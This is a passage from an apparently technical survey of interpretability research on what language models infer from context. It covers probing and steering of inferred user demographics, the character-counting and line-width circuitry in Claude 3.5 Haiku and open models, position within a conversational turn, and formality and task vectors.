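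The researchers tested the gender probes on text by real people. Without retraining the probes, they gave the model five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. The reading probe reached 0.85 and the control probe 0.70 in balanced accuracy, which weights men and women equally. This is some evidence that the reading probe had learned more than the habits of role-playing models. But men and women on Reddit differ in what they write about, so a word classifier trained on the role-played conversations and tested on the same comments would help measure how well word choice alone predicts gender.

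### Real users and their topics

Conversations with assistants are a harder test, because someone asking for a recipe has no reason to mention their age. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections of conversations in which the participants had described themselves. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with people from 75 countries, many of whom were instructed to discuss their values or something controversial. The Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 English conversations with people in India and the United States, most of which began with one of 560 prepared openings.

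The researchers trained linear probes at every layer of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. No participant appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising a person's style. They scored the probes by macro-averaged F1. For each group, F1 combines the share of members the probe finds with the share of its guesses of that group that are correct. The macro average counts every group equally, so a probe that always guesses the largest group scores badly.

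In the later layers, the probes usually beat both random guessing and always choosing the largest group, but not by enough to be useful. For Gemma on the Community Alignment Dataset, scores mostly stayed below 0.3. The best score for any attribute in either dataset was about 0.4 with all groups included, and about 0.7 with only two groups of equal size. English proficiency, which shows directly in the writing, was the easiest attribute to predict.

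Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, did poorly when asked to guess the user's group for each attribute after reading a PRISM conversation with its reasoning switched off. It beat always naming the largest group on only two attributes, gender (58.6% against 49.8%) and English proficiency (70.4% against 58.9%). For education it scored 33.0%, no better than random guessing. It named common groups too often, such as men, native speakers and people aged 18 to 34.

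Models' answers differ between groups of users, even though the models can barely tell who is writing. Neplenbroek and colleagues added 250 questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of the conversations and compared the answers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen3.6 27B. When the salary a model recommended differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

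The topic of the conversation predicted these differences best. On the Community Alignment Dataset, a regression on topics, linguistic features and demographics explained 78% of the variance in Llama's average salary recommendations. Llama recommended higher salaries when the conversation was about luxury travel and lower ones when it was about budgets or job searches. The researchers supplied the opening of the conversation for most participants, so this pattern can't be due only to different people choosing different topics.

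When people choose what to discuss, their topics can correlate with their demographics. In PRISM, younger users discuss job searches more often, which helps explain why they receive slightly lower salary recommendations. Women and non-binary people more often discuss gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and such conversations lead to more liberal answers on political questions. A model could produce both differences without inferring anyone's age or gender. But adding topics to the regressions reduced the influence of the demographic features by only about 14% on average, so topics explain only part of the differences between groups. Some effects have no obvious explanation. For example, people who had talked about pets were more likely to receive advice to see a doctor.

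These findings affect how to interpret the older steering results. If a conversation about budget travel lowers a salary recommendation, a direction fitted to the messages of poorer users could also lower it because the direction encodes the topic of those messages.

The low scores could also mean that the model inferred participants' traits but often got them wrong. The probes had to predict what participants reported about themselves, not what the model inferred about them. If a model confidently classified most women as men, for example, it would have a representation of its user's gender, but a probe for the user's actual gender would still fail.

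### When a different person takes over

If a model tracks its user, its internal representation of that user should change when somebody else starts typing. One researcher tested this in Llama-3.2-3B with probes trained on 600 role-played conversations to identify four age groups (child, adolescent, adult and older adult). Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new conversations in which the first two messages came from a user in one group and the last three from a user in another. In some, the first user announced the change, as when a child goes to bed and his mother takes over the computer. In others, the user changed without warning, as when a child's questions about a teddy bear were followed by a request for a memo about project deadlines.

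After an announcement, the reading at layer 20 switched to the new age group almost at once. Without one, the switch took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new group. The delay suggests that earlier messages still influence the reading, since a probe that responded only to the latest message shouldn't lag. But an announcement such as "this is his mother" also indicates the new user's age, so the faster switch doesn't show that the model detected a change of speaker.

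When the user changed to an adolescent, the probe gave the right answer immediately in every conversation. This may reflect the measure more than the model, because the researcher counted turns only until the probe's first right answer. In one conversation where the user changed from a child to an adult, the probe's reading passed through "adolescent". If uncertain readings tend to fall in the middle of the age range, adolescents will seem to be recognised fastest.

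The model was much worse at using the information. When asked for the user's age group, it usually answered "child", regardless of the correct answer. In a second task, the researcher assigned a random six-character string to each age group and asked the model to include the string for the user's group in its reply. Accuracy was again low, and was highest for children.

Steering towards the user's true age group improved performance on both tasks, and steering away from it reduced performance on the strings. The improvement on the other task is unsurprising, because the direction for an age group also promotes words associated with it. The result for the strings is more informative. They have no connection with age outside the prompt, so the model had to combine the added signal with the list it had been given to choose the right one. But the researcher supplied the correct age group by choosing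 the direction, so the result shows that the model can use a strong enough signal about age, not that it uses the signal it forms by itself.

### From a hobby to a gender

Neuron tracing starts from something the model writes about the user and works backwards. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its graphs consist of the model's own MLP neurons, so unlike the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, they don't require training a second network to imitate the model.

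In one prompt, a user mentions going to the gym regularly to lift heavy weights and asks for the information box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about themselves. The researchers began the reply with the first lines of the box, up to "gender =", and the model continued with "Male". Starting the reply this way forces the model to state a gender, which it might otherwise not have mentioned.

They then calculated how much each neuron contributed to that choice. They first made the model approximately linear for this one prompt by holding fixed the attention weights and the other quantities that make its response nonlinear. The contribution of a neuron is then

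contribution = activation × (change in output score per unit of activation)

The output score is the sum of the raw scores for the five most likely next tokens. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the output score, which is 100 in total. The neuron contributes 0.6, or 0.6% of the total, which is above the 0.5% threshold for inclusion in the graph. The same calculation between pairs of neurons gives the connections.

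To find the neurons that distinguish genders, the researchers repeated this for many stated preferences and compared the contributions. One neuron in layer 24 contributed more in every example with a male user than in any other example, averaging 5.2% of the total for male users and 1.0% for everyone else. In earlier work, a language model generated a description of this neuron that links it to gender markers. Two neurons whose descriptions mention gender identity and LGBTQ+ experience separated non-binary users from other users almost perfectly. The best neuron for women was less selective, contributing 5.0% for women and 2.3% for everyone else.

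This gives a candidate path from weightlifting to "Male", which neither a probe nor steering would provide. But the path may not contain a belief about the user. Layer 24 is late in a 32-layer model, and a neuron there could just promote the word "Male" after other parts of the model have determined the answer. Arora and colleagues confirmed their graph for questions about state capitals by changing groups of neurons. For instance, suppressing the neurons for Texas made the model name another state's capital. They report no such intervention for gender.

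They also note that the model's inferences about the user are hard to locate because they don't sit at a fixed token position. The model may leave the clue about the gym where it is and work out the gender only when the information box requires one. It could also infer the gender earlier, at positions that vary with the wording of the prompt.

### Using the model's own answers as the target

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, avoid the problem of comparing the model's inference with the user's true identity. They define a model's belief about its user as the probabilities it gives to the answers when asked, and look for a compact vector that carries this belief. Their method uses two frozen copies of the same model, a teacher and a student:

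1. After each conversation, the researchers ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. They vary the wording and the order of the options and average the results. This gives a set of probabilities b for each of 13 attributes.
2. The teacher reads the conversation. A learned matrix A compresses its activation h at the last token, at one chosen layer, into a vector v of 128 numbers: v = Ah.
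3. The student receives only the question. A second learned matrix B turns v into a change in the student's activation: h′ = h + Bv, where h is now the student's own activation.
4. Training adjusts A and B, and nothing else, until the student's probabilities match b as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

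The student never sees the conversation, so v must carry whatever information from it the student needs to answer like the model that saw it. The researchers can then train a probe on v to read the model's belief, or change v and use B to write a different belief into the model.

They trained on about 50,000 texts, a mixture of real conversations and prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Probes on the 128 numbers did nearly as well as probes on the full activation. Their macro F1 scores were within 4 points of each other for all three models, and on Llama-3.1-8B they were 0.67 from the 128 numbers and 0.70 from the full activation. These scores are far above those of Neplenbroek and colleagues, but the probes only had to predict the model's own answers, so matching a model's mistake counted as a success. The lower baseline was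 a probe on random vectors, which is much easier to beat than a classifier given the words.

Another comparison supports the doubts about artificial conversations. The researchers put explicit statements about the user in front of ordinary requests and trained probes on the resulting activations. The probe for Llama scored 0.99 on new examples of the same kind but only 0.43 on natural conversations. A probe trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the explicit statements. Part of the first probe's drop may come from a change of target, because it was trained on what users had stated and tested on what the model had inferred. Even so, a near-perfect score on stated attributes is evidently a poor guide to how well a probe will detect unstated ones.

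The clearest gain was in steering. To change the inferred gender from male to female, for example, Holmov and colleagues subtracted the average v for users taken to be men from the average for those taken to be women, and added the difference through B. In Llama, such changes moved 78% of the multiple-choice answers to the intended value, compared with 21% for a change of the same size to the full activation and 13% for a random change. The advantage over steering the full activation was smaller in the other two models, at 23 percentage points in OLMo-3-7B and 13 in Qwen3-8B.

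However, altering one attribute in Llama also changed answers about the other 12 attributes an average of 37% of the time. Some of this could be sensible, since a model that takes a user to have a university degree may also expect a higher income. But v could also summarize the topic of the conversation. The 13 attributes have only 44 possible values in total, so v's 128 numbers leave plenty of room for the topic, and a student that received the topic could infer much of the rest. Testing how well v predicts the topic among users with the same inferred attributes would show how much information about the topic it carries beyond those attributes.

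Most of the steering scores come from the kind of question used in training, so on their own they show only that v controls how the model answers questions about its user. The researchers also give examples in which changing v alters the main character of a story or the choice of a film. Changing the intent that Llama attributed to the user also changed how often it refused requests, while changing the inferred gender had about as little effect as a random change. This is better evidence that the model ordinarily uses such an inference, at least for intent.

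The vectors for different users were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 to their common centre. The probes decoded that centre as a European man with a middle income, no political leaning, no strong emotion and no harmful intent, but only the lack of harmful intent had high confidence. Holmov and colleagues think the training conversations shaped this default, so it may reflect the people in their data as much as the model's default assumptions about a user who hasn't written anything yet.

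## Line width and position within a turn

Layout is easier to study than a user's age or gender because anyone can measure it exactly. In many emails, court rulings and source code files, lines break before they exceed a fixed number of characters. A model that continues such a text has to infer this width from the earlier lines and apply it to the current one, although its tokens aren't labeled with their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, and researchers understand this mechanism better than the one for any other context fact.

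Researchers took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The same words appeared at many widths, so a model couldn't infer the width from the subject matter. By the third line, the model assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places at every width.

One of the paper's prompts has a line width of 50 characters. Its first two lines have 49 and 47 characters, and the third begins "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 characters including the space before it. That would bring the line to 51, so the model starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46, so the model writes it on the same line.

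The earlier lines only narrow the width to between 49 and 52 characters. The first line has 49, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53. "Aluminum" would fit if the width were 51 or 52, so it seems reasonable that the model gave the line break a probability of 0.79 rather than something closer to 1.

### Counting characters

Before the first layer, each token's vector already contains information about the token's length. In that layer, mainly five attention heads turn these lengths into a running count of characters. For about four tokens after a line break, one of these heads attends to the break and outputs a count of roughly 5 to 20 characters. After that, it outputs about 40, the length of eight five-character tokens, and adjusts this up or down depending on whether the recent tokens are long or short. The other heads do the same over different distances. The sum of the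 five heads' outputs predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Using 11 heads from the first two layers raises this to 0.97.

To see how the model represents the count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix, and six dimensions of the residual stream capture 95% of their variance. Ten learned features divide the curve into overlapping stretches. At the word "called", two neighbouring features are active, one for counts of roughly 35 to 55 and one for roughly 45 to 65. Each feature strengthens and then weakens as the line grows.

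A curve stores 150 counts better than a single straight direction would. With a straight direction, either the largest values would have to be enormous, or neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart. The curve also lets the model do the next step, comparing the count with the line width.

### Comparing the count with the width

The model represents the line width at line breaks, where separate features respond to the length of the line that just ended. In the middle of a line, attention heads called boundary heads compare the current count with that width. Each head rotates the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a width a certain distance away.

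A circle is enough to show the principle. Suppose the model places a count c at an angle of 2.4c degrees and a width w at 2.4w degrees, and a head turns the count forward by 8 characters. The match between the two is then

match = cos(2.4° × (w − c − 8))

The match is 1 when 8 characters remain, as after "called", but only 0.23 at a count of 10 in the same text. If the count and the width were numbers on a line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising with the count instead of peaking at a particular distance. The model's actual curve bends through more dimensions than a circle, which lets the model distinguish nearby counts more sharply.

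The model needs more than one boundary head to determine how many characters remain in a line, because a single head can give similar outputs at different distances, as one does with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset, and the sum of their outputs is distinct for each distance.

So the model stores the line width instead of carrying it from word to word. A probe for width on ordinary words would mostly miss it, although a few of the counting features respond more strongly in wide text. It isn't known how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width. It might use the longest line so far or an average that favors recent lines.

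### Deciding whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, features respond to the approaching end of the line regardless of the next word. At about 90% of its depth, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance.

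In the attribution graph for the "aluminum" line, the most influential feature activates when the next word would be too long to fit on the line. Its two main inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" as the next word and one that detects the approaching line boundary. The most influential feature raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues haven't worked out how the model handles words made of several tokens, or cases where a long word and a short one are both likely.

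### Changing the count

The number of tokens since the last line break gives a fair estimate of the character count, so a probe's high score would be weak evidence on its own. The interventions are more convincing. When the researchers removed the subspace that holds the count, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but barely worse at predicting other tokens. This suggests that the model uses the count and represents it separately from the subject matter, because removing a subspace that carried both should have damaged the other predictions.

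They also replaced the count at the end of the "aluminum" line with the average activation for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Overwriting the estimate of remaining space had the same effect.

A third test targeted the heads that do the counting. In listings of code changes, "@@" marks a place where a line's own text may begin, and some of these heads attend to it there. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line lengths, these heads attended to it as well as to the line breaks, and the model no longer reliably predicted a break. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings, and most lowered the probability of a break only moderately. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly code symbols and delimiters, and strings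 that drew more of the heads' attention tended to lower it more.

### Probes for the wrong quantities

The researchers had first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They write that they were training probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current token position and the line width. They hadn't thought to separate the width from the count, hadn't expected to find the width only at line breaks, and had looked for a single straight direction. The researchers later used the learned features to find the right quantities, but dozens of these features seemed only vaguely related to line breaks until they were measured on text of known width.

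Most studies of context facts look for categories, such as whether the language is French or German, or whether the speaker is a user or a tool. A context fact can also be a quantity that the model represents along a curve, and a yes-or-no probe can easily miss it. A probe for whether a text has a fixed width might score perfectly without revealing that the model represents a count, a width and the difference between them. A probe for whether the count is about 40 would find a direction, but that direction would respond to only one stretch of the curve.

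### Reproductions in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), researchers at T-Tech tested several families of open models on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. They measured how often each model's top prediction was a line break where one belonged, and how well a linear probe could read the character count at each layer. For GPT-2 and Gemma-3, the table gives the range of accuracy across each family.

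| Model | Correct line breaks | Best R² for the count | Layer of best R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% | 0.49 | 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

Size doesn't explain the differences, since the largest GPT-2 does far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects that training data matter more, because some models were trained on more fixed-width text. Probe scores don't explain the differences either, since the two Pythia models have nearly the same R² but the larger one places almost twice as many line breaks correctly. The smaller one may count well enough but fail at a later step, such as comparing the count with the line width.

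The results differ from the original study's in where the count is easiest to read. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear probe reached an R² of 0.985 after the first two layers, whereas in the open models the best layer was never one of the first two. Three dimensions also usually held most of the curve in the open models, compared with six in Haiku. These may be real differences between models, but T-Tech used a single line width and Gurnee and colleagues used many, so the measurements aren't strictly comparable.

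T-Tech's evidence is correlational, and the helix is weaker evidence than it looks. The curves come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In a neuroscience commentary, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that this method produces oscillating components from any data that change smoothly, even if nothing in them oscillates. In three of T-Tech's models, the helix completes one turn in about 155 characters, almost exactly the line length.

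Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, provide better evidence because they intervened on the count in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how far the model's first predicted line break was from the right place in text 150 characters wide. Removing the three main directions of the curve at layer 5 raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. So this model also relies on something in that subspace.

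The model doesn't seem to rely on the particular helix that probes find. The researchers trained one probe to predict the character count and two more to predict its sine and cosine. Removing those three directions had little effect at line widths up to 150, perhaps because other directions carry the same information. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variance in these probe readings for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the counts ran to 300, because the curve didn't turn a second time. The period of about 155 characters therefore seems to reflect the range the researchers measured rather than a fixed code in the model.

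Todd and colleagues also trained the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it on where line breaks belong. The average error over widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the text. This is good evidence that the count matters for the task, but weaker evidence for the helix. Training the model towards a plain numerical count gave an error of 7.9, nearly as low. When the researchers copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9, so the training must have improved other things too.

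The counting curve and the ability to predict line breaks seem to appear together during training. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer on synthetic text with one fixed width. The curve emerged fairly abruptly, at the same time as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the count's subspace had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve took shape. Because the width never varied, the experiment covers only counting and not how a model infers the width from earlier lines.

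### Counting down to other endings

Models also have to stop at a set length in tasks unrelated to line breaks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given length, such as ten words ending in "telescope". Three attention heads in layer 18 attend to the "-word" token after the number, and their combined output grows as the sentence approaches its target length.

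The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. The researchers showed the model two random strings of equal length, each enclosed in backticks, followed by a third. They then replaced the activations at the closing backticks of the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. This shows that the model stores the length at the closing backticks, much as Haiku stores line width at line breaks and Pythia stores sentiment at commas. The heads compare position with length using the same kind of aligned curves as in Haiku. Two of the three researchers also worked on the original study, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it extends the result to another company's model.

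To find other uses of the heads, Dunefsky and colleagues built a probe from the heads' output and ran it on a large collection of text. The probe responded near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, near the ends of cells in text tables, and on most tokens in a haiku. A tweet in an article often has no marked beginning or stated limit, so the model must first recognise the kind of text. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples show the range of uses but not how common each one is.

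### Position within a turn

A reply in a conversation usually has no set length, so researchers can measure how far a position is from the end only after the model has stopped.

One researcher tested whether a 16-layer Llama model tracks position within a turn, using 50 conversations in which the model had written both sides. The researcher gave each token a number p, which rose from 0 to 0.5 over the user's turn and from 0.5 to 1 over the assistant's. If the model represents position along a line, a linear probe should predict p from the activations. If it represents position around a circle, returning to the start with each new question, probes should predict sin(2πp) and cos(2πp). Both kinds of probe worked about equally well. A helix would explain this, because it moves around a circle and along a line at once. When the researcher shuffled the activations among the tokens as a control,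 neither kind did better than always guessing the average.

This is the weakest evidence in the section. The control shows little more than that the signal isn't due to chance. Shuffling also removes the smooth change from one token to the next, and that smooth change can itself produce false oscillations in a principal component analysis. A long article divided into imaginary turns would have been a better control. The researcher acknowledges that the probes may also have detected each token's ordinary position in the text, and did not run any interventions.

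Studies of output length show more clearly how much can be predicted from the text alone. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens a model had yet to write. On school mathematics problems, the probe for Qwen3-32B was wrong by 33 tokens on average, compared with 86 for always guessing the median. Other probes predicted the full length of an answer before the model wrote its first word. In one comparison, a simple regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved about half of the probe's improvement, so the activations added only about half of it.

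Predicting progress as a share of the total length is harder. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), linear probes placed tokens in the right tenth of a model's reasoning about 30% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Predicting from the number of tokens so far was a strong baseline. Some of the error is unavoidable, because a model that continues from the same point several times will stop at different lengths.

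*The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, by Rufail, Huang and colleagues, reports that activations in Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen models follow a helix that makes exactly one turn over a chain of reasoning. Here too, smooth data alone can produce one slow turn over the whole recording, so the interventions are more important than the shape. Removing the attention heads most responsible for the signal made the models write considerably longer outputs. Moving the activations along the helix at a different speed changed the output length, and reasoning was most accurate at 0.85 times the normal speed. But replacing the natural curve with an artificial helix of constant speed made the reasoning collapse. Rufail and colleagues infer that the same directions also carry numerical content, so the signal is not cleanly separate from the problem being solved.

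*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) changed the length of reasoning without relying on a helix, by steering a model towards or away from the activations typical of finishing. At moderate strengths the reasoning became steadily shorter or longer, and at the lower end of that range accuracy changed by only about 1%. Beyond a strength of about 0.8, the model repeated the same steps, so the extra length no longer reflected extra work. The results at moderate strengths show that the steering direction can influence when the model stops. They don't show that it measures how far the model has come, because a direction that represented only a readiness to conclude would produce the same results.

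## How formal the text is and what task is under way

Researchers usually look for a single vector that represents formality or the task under way, which they can compute from one set of texts and add to the model's activations on another. This is simpler than tracking line width, which requires a curve and several attention heads.

### A direction for formality

The usual choice for formality is the difference-of-means direction, computed from activations at one layer:

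s = (mean activation on formal sentences) − (mean activation on informal sentences)

If every formal sentence has an informal paraphrase, s is also the average of the differences within the pairs, so it is shorter when those differences point in different directions. For instance, (1, 0) and (1, 0) average to a vector of length 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), a vector of length about 0.71. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links this variation in direction to weaker steering across a range of datasets.

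GYAFC, a standard collection of paraphrases, pairs formal and informal sentences about entertainment, music, family and relationships. The two sentences in a pair are supposed to have the same content. Suppose the informal one is "omg go see it, its sooo good" and the formal one is "I recommend this film, as it is very good." Both praise the same film, but the formal one is also calmer, correctly spelled and more explicit about its reason. Averaging over many pairs removes the films, because each film appears on both sides, but keeps differences that recur in most pairs. The resulting direction may therefore partly represent calmness or correct spelling.

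A trained probe generally finds a different direction from the difference of means, because it gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot within each group. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was never the best one for steering. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They didn't test formality, but a highly accurate formality probe may also be a poor choice for steering.

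### Slang with the word held constant

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, used a different contrast. They collected sentences in which the same word is slang in one and literal in another, such as "That movie was straight fire" and a sentence about a fire in London. They ran examples in English, Hebrew and Russian through Gemma-2-9B-IT and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the ambiguous word. For each feature they computed

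Δ = (share of slang tokens where it is active) − (share of literal tokens where it is active)

The researchers then listed the 100 features with the highest Δ in each language. Nine features at layer 9 and ten at layer 20 were on all three lists. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels, the three lists shared fewer than one feature on average and never more than seven.

The word is the same in both uses, so it can't explain this result, but the surrounding words might, because slang "fire" tends to appear near mentions of films and music. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the two uses can differ in meaning, topic and feeling. They also argue that nobody should expect a clean separation, since speaking informally partly means choosing different things to say. If they are right, formality is only partly separable from content in any model.

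The researchers combined the ten features from layer 20 into one vector and added it at every token the model generated. The model completed 20 sentence openings in each of nine languages, six of which had not been used to choose the features. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. In those six languages, the average rating fell from 0.55 with the strongest push towards formality to 0.25 with the strongest push towards informality. The correlation between steering towards informality and rated formality ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese, so steering strength accounted for only about a tenth to a quarter of the variation. The ratings are also rough, with a correlation of 0.62 with human ratings in the four languages the researchers checked.

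The vector seems to represent more than a list of English slang, because Russian text steered with it used Russian slang. About 90% of completions stayed in the intended language, and most of the others switched to English.

### How much meaning survives

Openings such as "I think that..." leave the content up to the model, so Kialy and colleagues couldn't measure loss of meaning against an original text. Older work on style steering has a similar gap. In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) computed vectors for sentiment, emotion and Shakespearean English in the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca. For each style, they subtracted the average activation on other styles from the average activation on that style. Steering changed the sentiment of answers to subjective questions, such as what German bread rolls taste like, but not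 noticeably that of answers to factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa. Unchanged sentiment doesn't show that the factual answers were still correct. Steering too strongly sometimes produced nonsense.

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same institute, asked 190 people to rate text steered towards six emotions. Moderate steering strengthened most of the intended emotions and kept the text comprehensible. The effect was largest for disgust and very small for surprise. However, a comprehensible text can still express something different from the original.

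When a model rewrites an existing text, researchers can measure both the style of the result and whether it keeps the original meaning. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) does this for formality on the GYAFC dataset, with a classifier for style and a separate measure for meaning. However, it controls style through prompts instead of activations. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) applied both kinds of measure to steering. Their models rewrote a text in the style of a particular author, which includes formality but also many other features.

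Researchers found separate directions for four aspects of an author's style: figurative language, tone, perspective and structure. For each aspect, they had a model paraphrase a sample of the author's writing so that the aspect became its opposite, for example by making figurative language literal. They then subtracted the activations on the paraphrases from those on the original. The four directions had a common component but otherwise partly conflicted, so a plain average would cancel some of the style. The researchers instead weighted the components by size and by agreement across aspects.

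On Reddit and Twitter posts, the merged vector matched the author's style better than two methods that use a single contrast, on all three style measures and with both models tested. With Qwen3-4B, it also preserved meaning better than those methods. The rewritten text's similarity in meaning to the original was 0.82 for Reddit, 0.75 for Twitter and 0.86 for longer texts. One vector may therefore be enough to apply a complex style, even if finding it takes more than one contrast. But Tran and colleagues also searched for how strongly they could apply the vector to each text before the output broke down, which may account for some of the improvement.

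Their paraphrases also held content and style only roughly constant. Changing tone or vocabulary left other aspects mostly unchanged, but changing structure or perspective tended to alter them too.

### How models pick up the style around them

Models also adapt their style without steering. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues. The dialogues came from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday conversations written by English learners. To compare the length of each reply with that of the previous turn, the researchers used

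match = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the two lengths. A reply of 30 words to a turn of 10 scores 0.5, and a reply of 12 words scores 0.91. They used the same formula for how often each turn contained function words such as pronouns and articles.

In 81% of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the models' replies matched the length of the previous turn significantly better than randomly chosen turns did. For function words, the models had the higher average score in 92% of combinations. The models often converged more than people did, and in 79% of combinations their replies reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the original human replies did. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, generally converged less than models with only basic training.

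Some of the apparent similarity between models' and people's word use does not come from adapting to the conversation. The largest Llama model without instruction tuning used fewer quantifiers, such as "some" and "many", than people did, whether or not the previous turn contained one. It still seemed to match people closely because most human turns contain no quantifiers.

On most measures, the models' replies resembled their own character's earlier turns more than the other speaker's. So the models were partly continuing a character's style, as well as adapting to the person addressing them. Blevins and colleagues suspect this comes from training on documents with a consistent style. They didn't measure formality directly. Researchers could test whether models use a formality direction to match a conversation's register by removing that direction and checking whether the replies still match.

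### Extracting a task from examples

A prompt can set a task without naming it. Given "hot → cold, big → small, wet → dry, clean →", a model will usually write "dirty". In October 2023, two groups reported that a single vector can carry much of what the model infers from such examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built theirs from the outputs of a few attention heads. For antonyms in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the method works as follows:

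1. Run many antonym prompts through the model and record the average output of each of its 448 attention heads at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, as in "hot → small, big → dry, wet → cold, clean →". The examples no longer show a consistent relationship, so "dirty" becomes less likely.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises. If it goes from 0.10 to 0.25, the head's causal effect is 0.15.
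4. Average each head's effect over many prompts and tasks, and keep the ten heads with the largest effects.
5. Add together the average outputs of these ten heads on antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.

The same ten heads serve every task, and only their average outputs differ. They mostly attend to the answers in the examples.

Todd and colleagues then gave GPT-J a word with no examples and added the antonym vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. GPT-J wrote the correct antonym 48.2% of the time, compared with 24.3% when they added the average of the whole residual stream instead of the ten heads' outputs. Across six tasks, the function vectors raised accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly when it had ten examples, so they measure how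 much of its existing ability the vector recovers.

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the antonym of x within five tokens 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it. In this test, the researchers added the vector at every new token as well as at the end of the prompt.

The vector does more than favour certain words. When it is converted directly into word probabilities, the top words include "lesser", "wrong" and "negate", but an artificial vector built to favour the same top 100 words achieved only 4.8% accuracy. Function vectors also had much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to carry out the task the vector specifies.

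In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) prompted models with examples of a task, followed by an unrelated word, such as "plum", and an arrow. They took the whole activation at that last arrow as the task vector, using an unrelated word so that the vector wouldn't depend on the real question. Then they ran the real question without examples and replaced the activation at its arrow with the task vector. On 18 tasks with one-token answers, this preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models achieved with examples.

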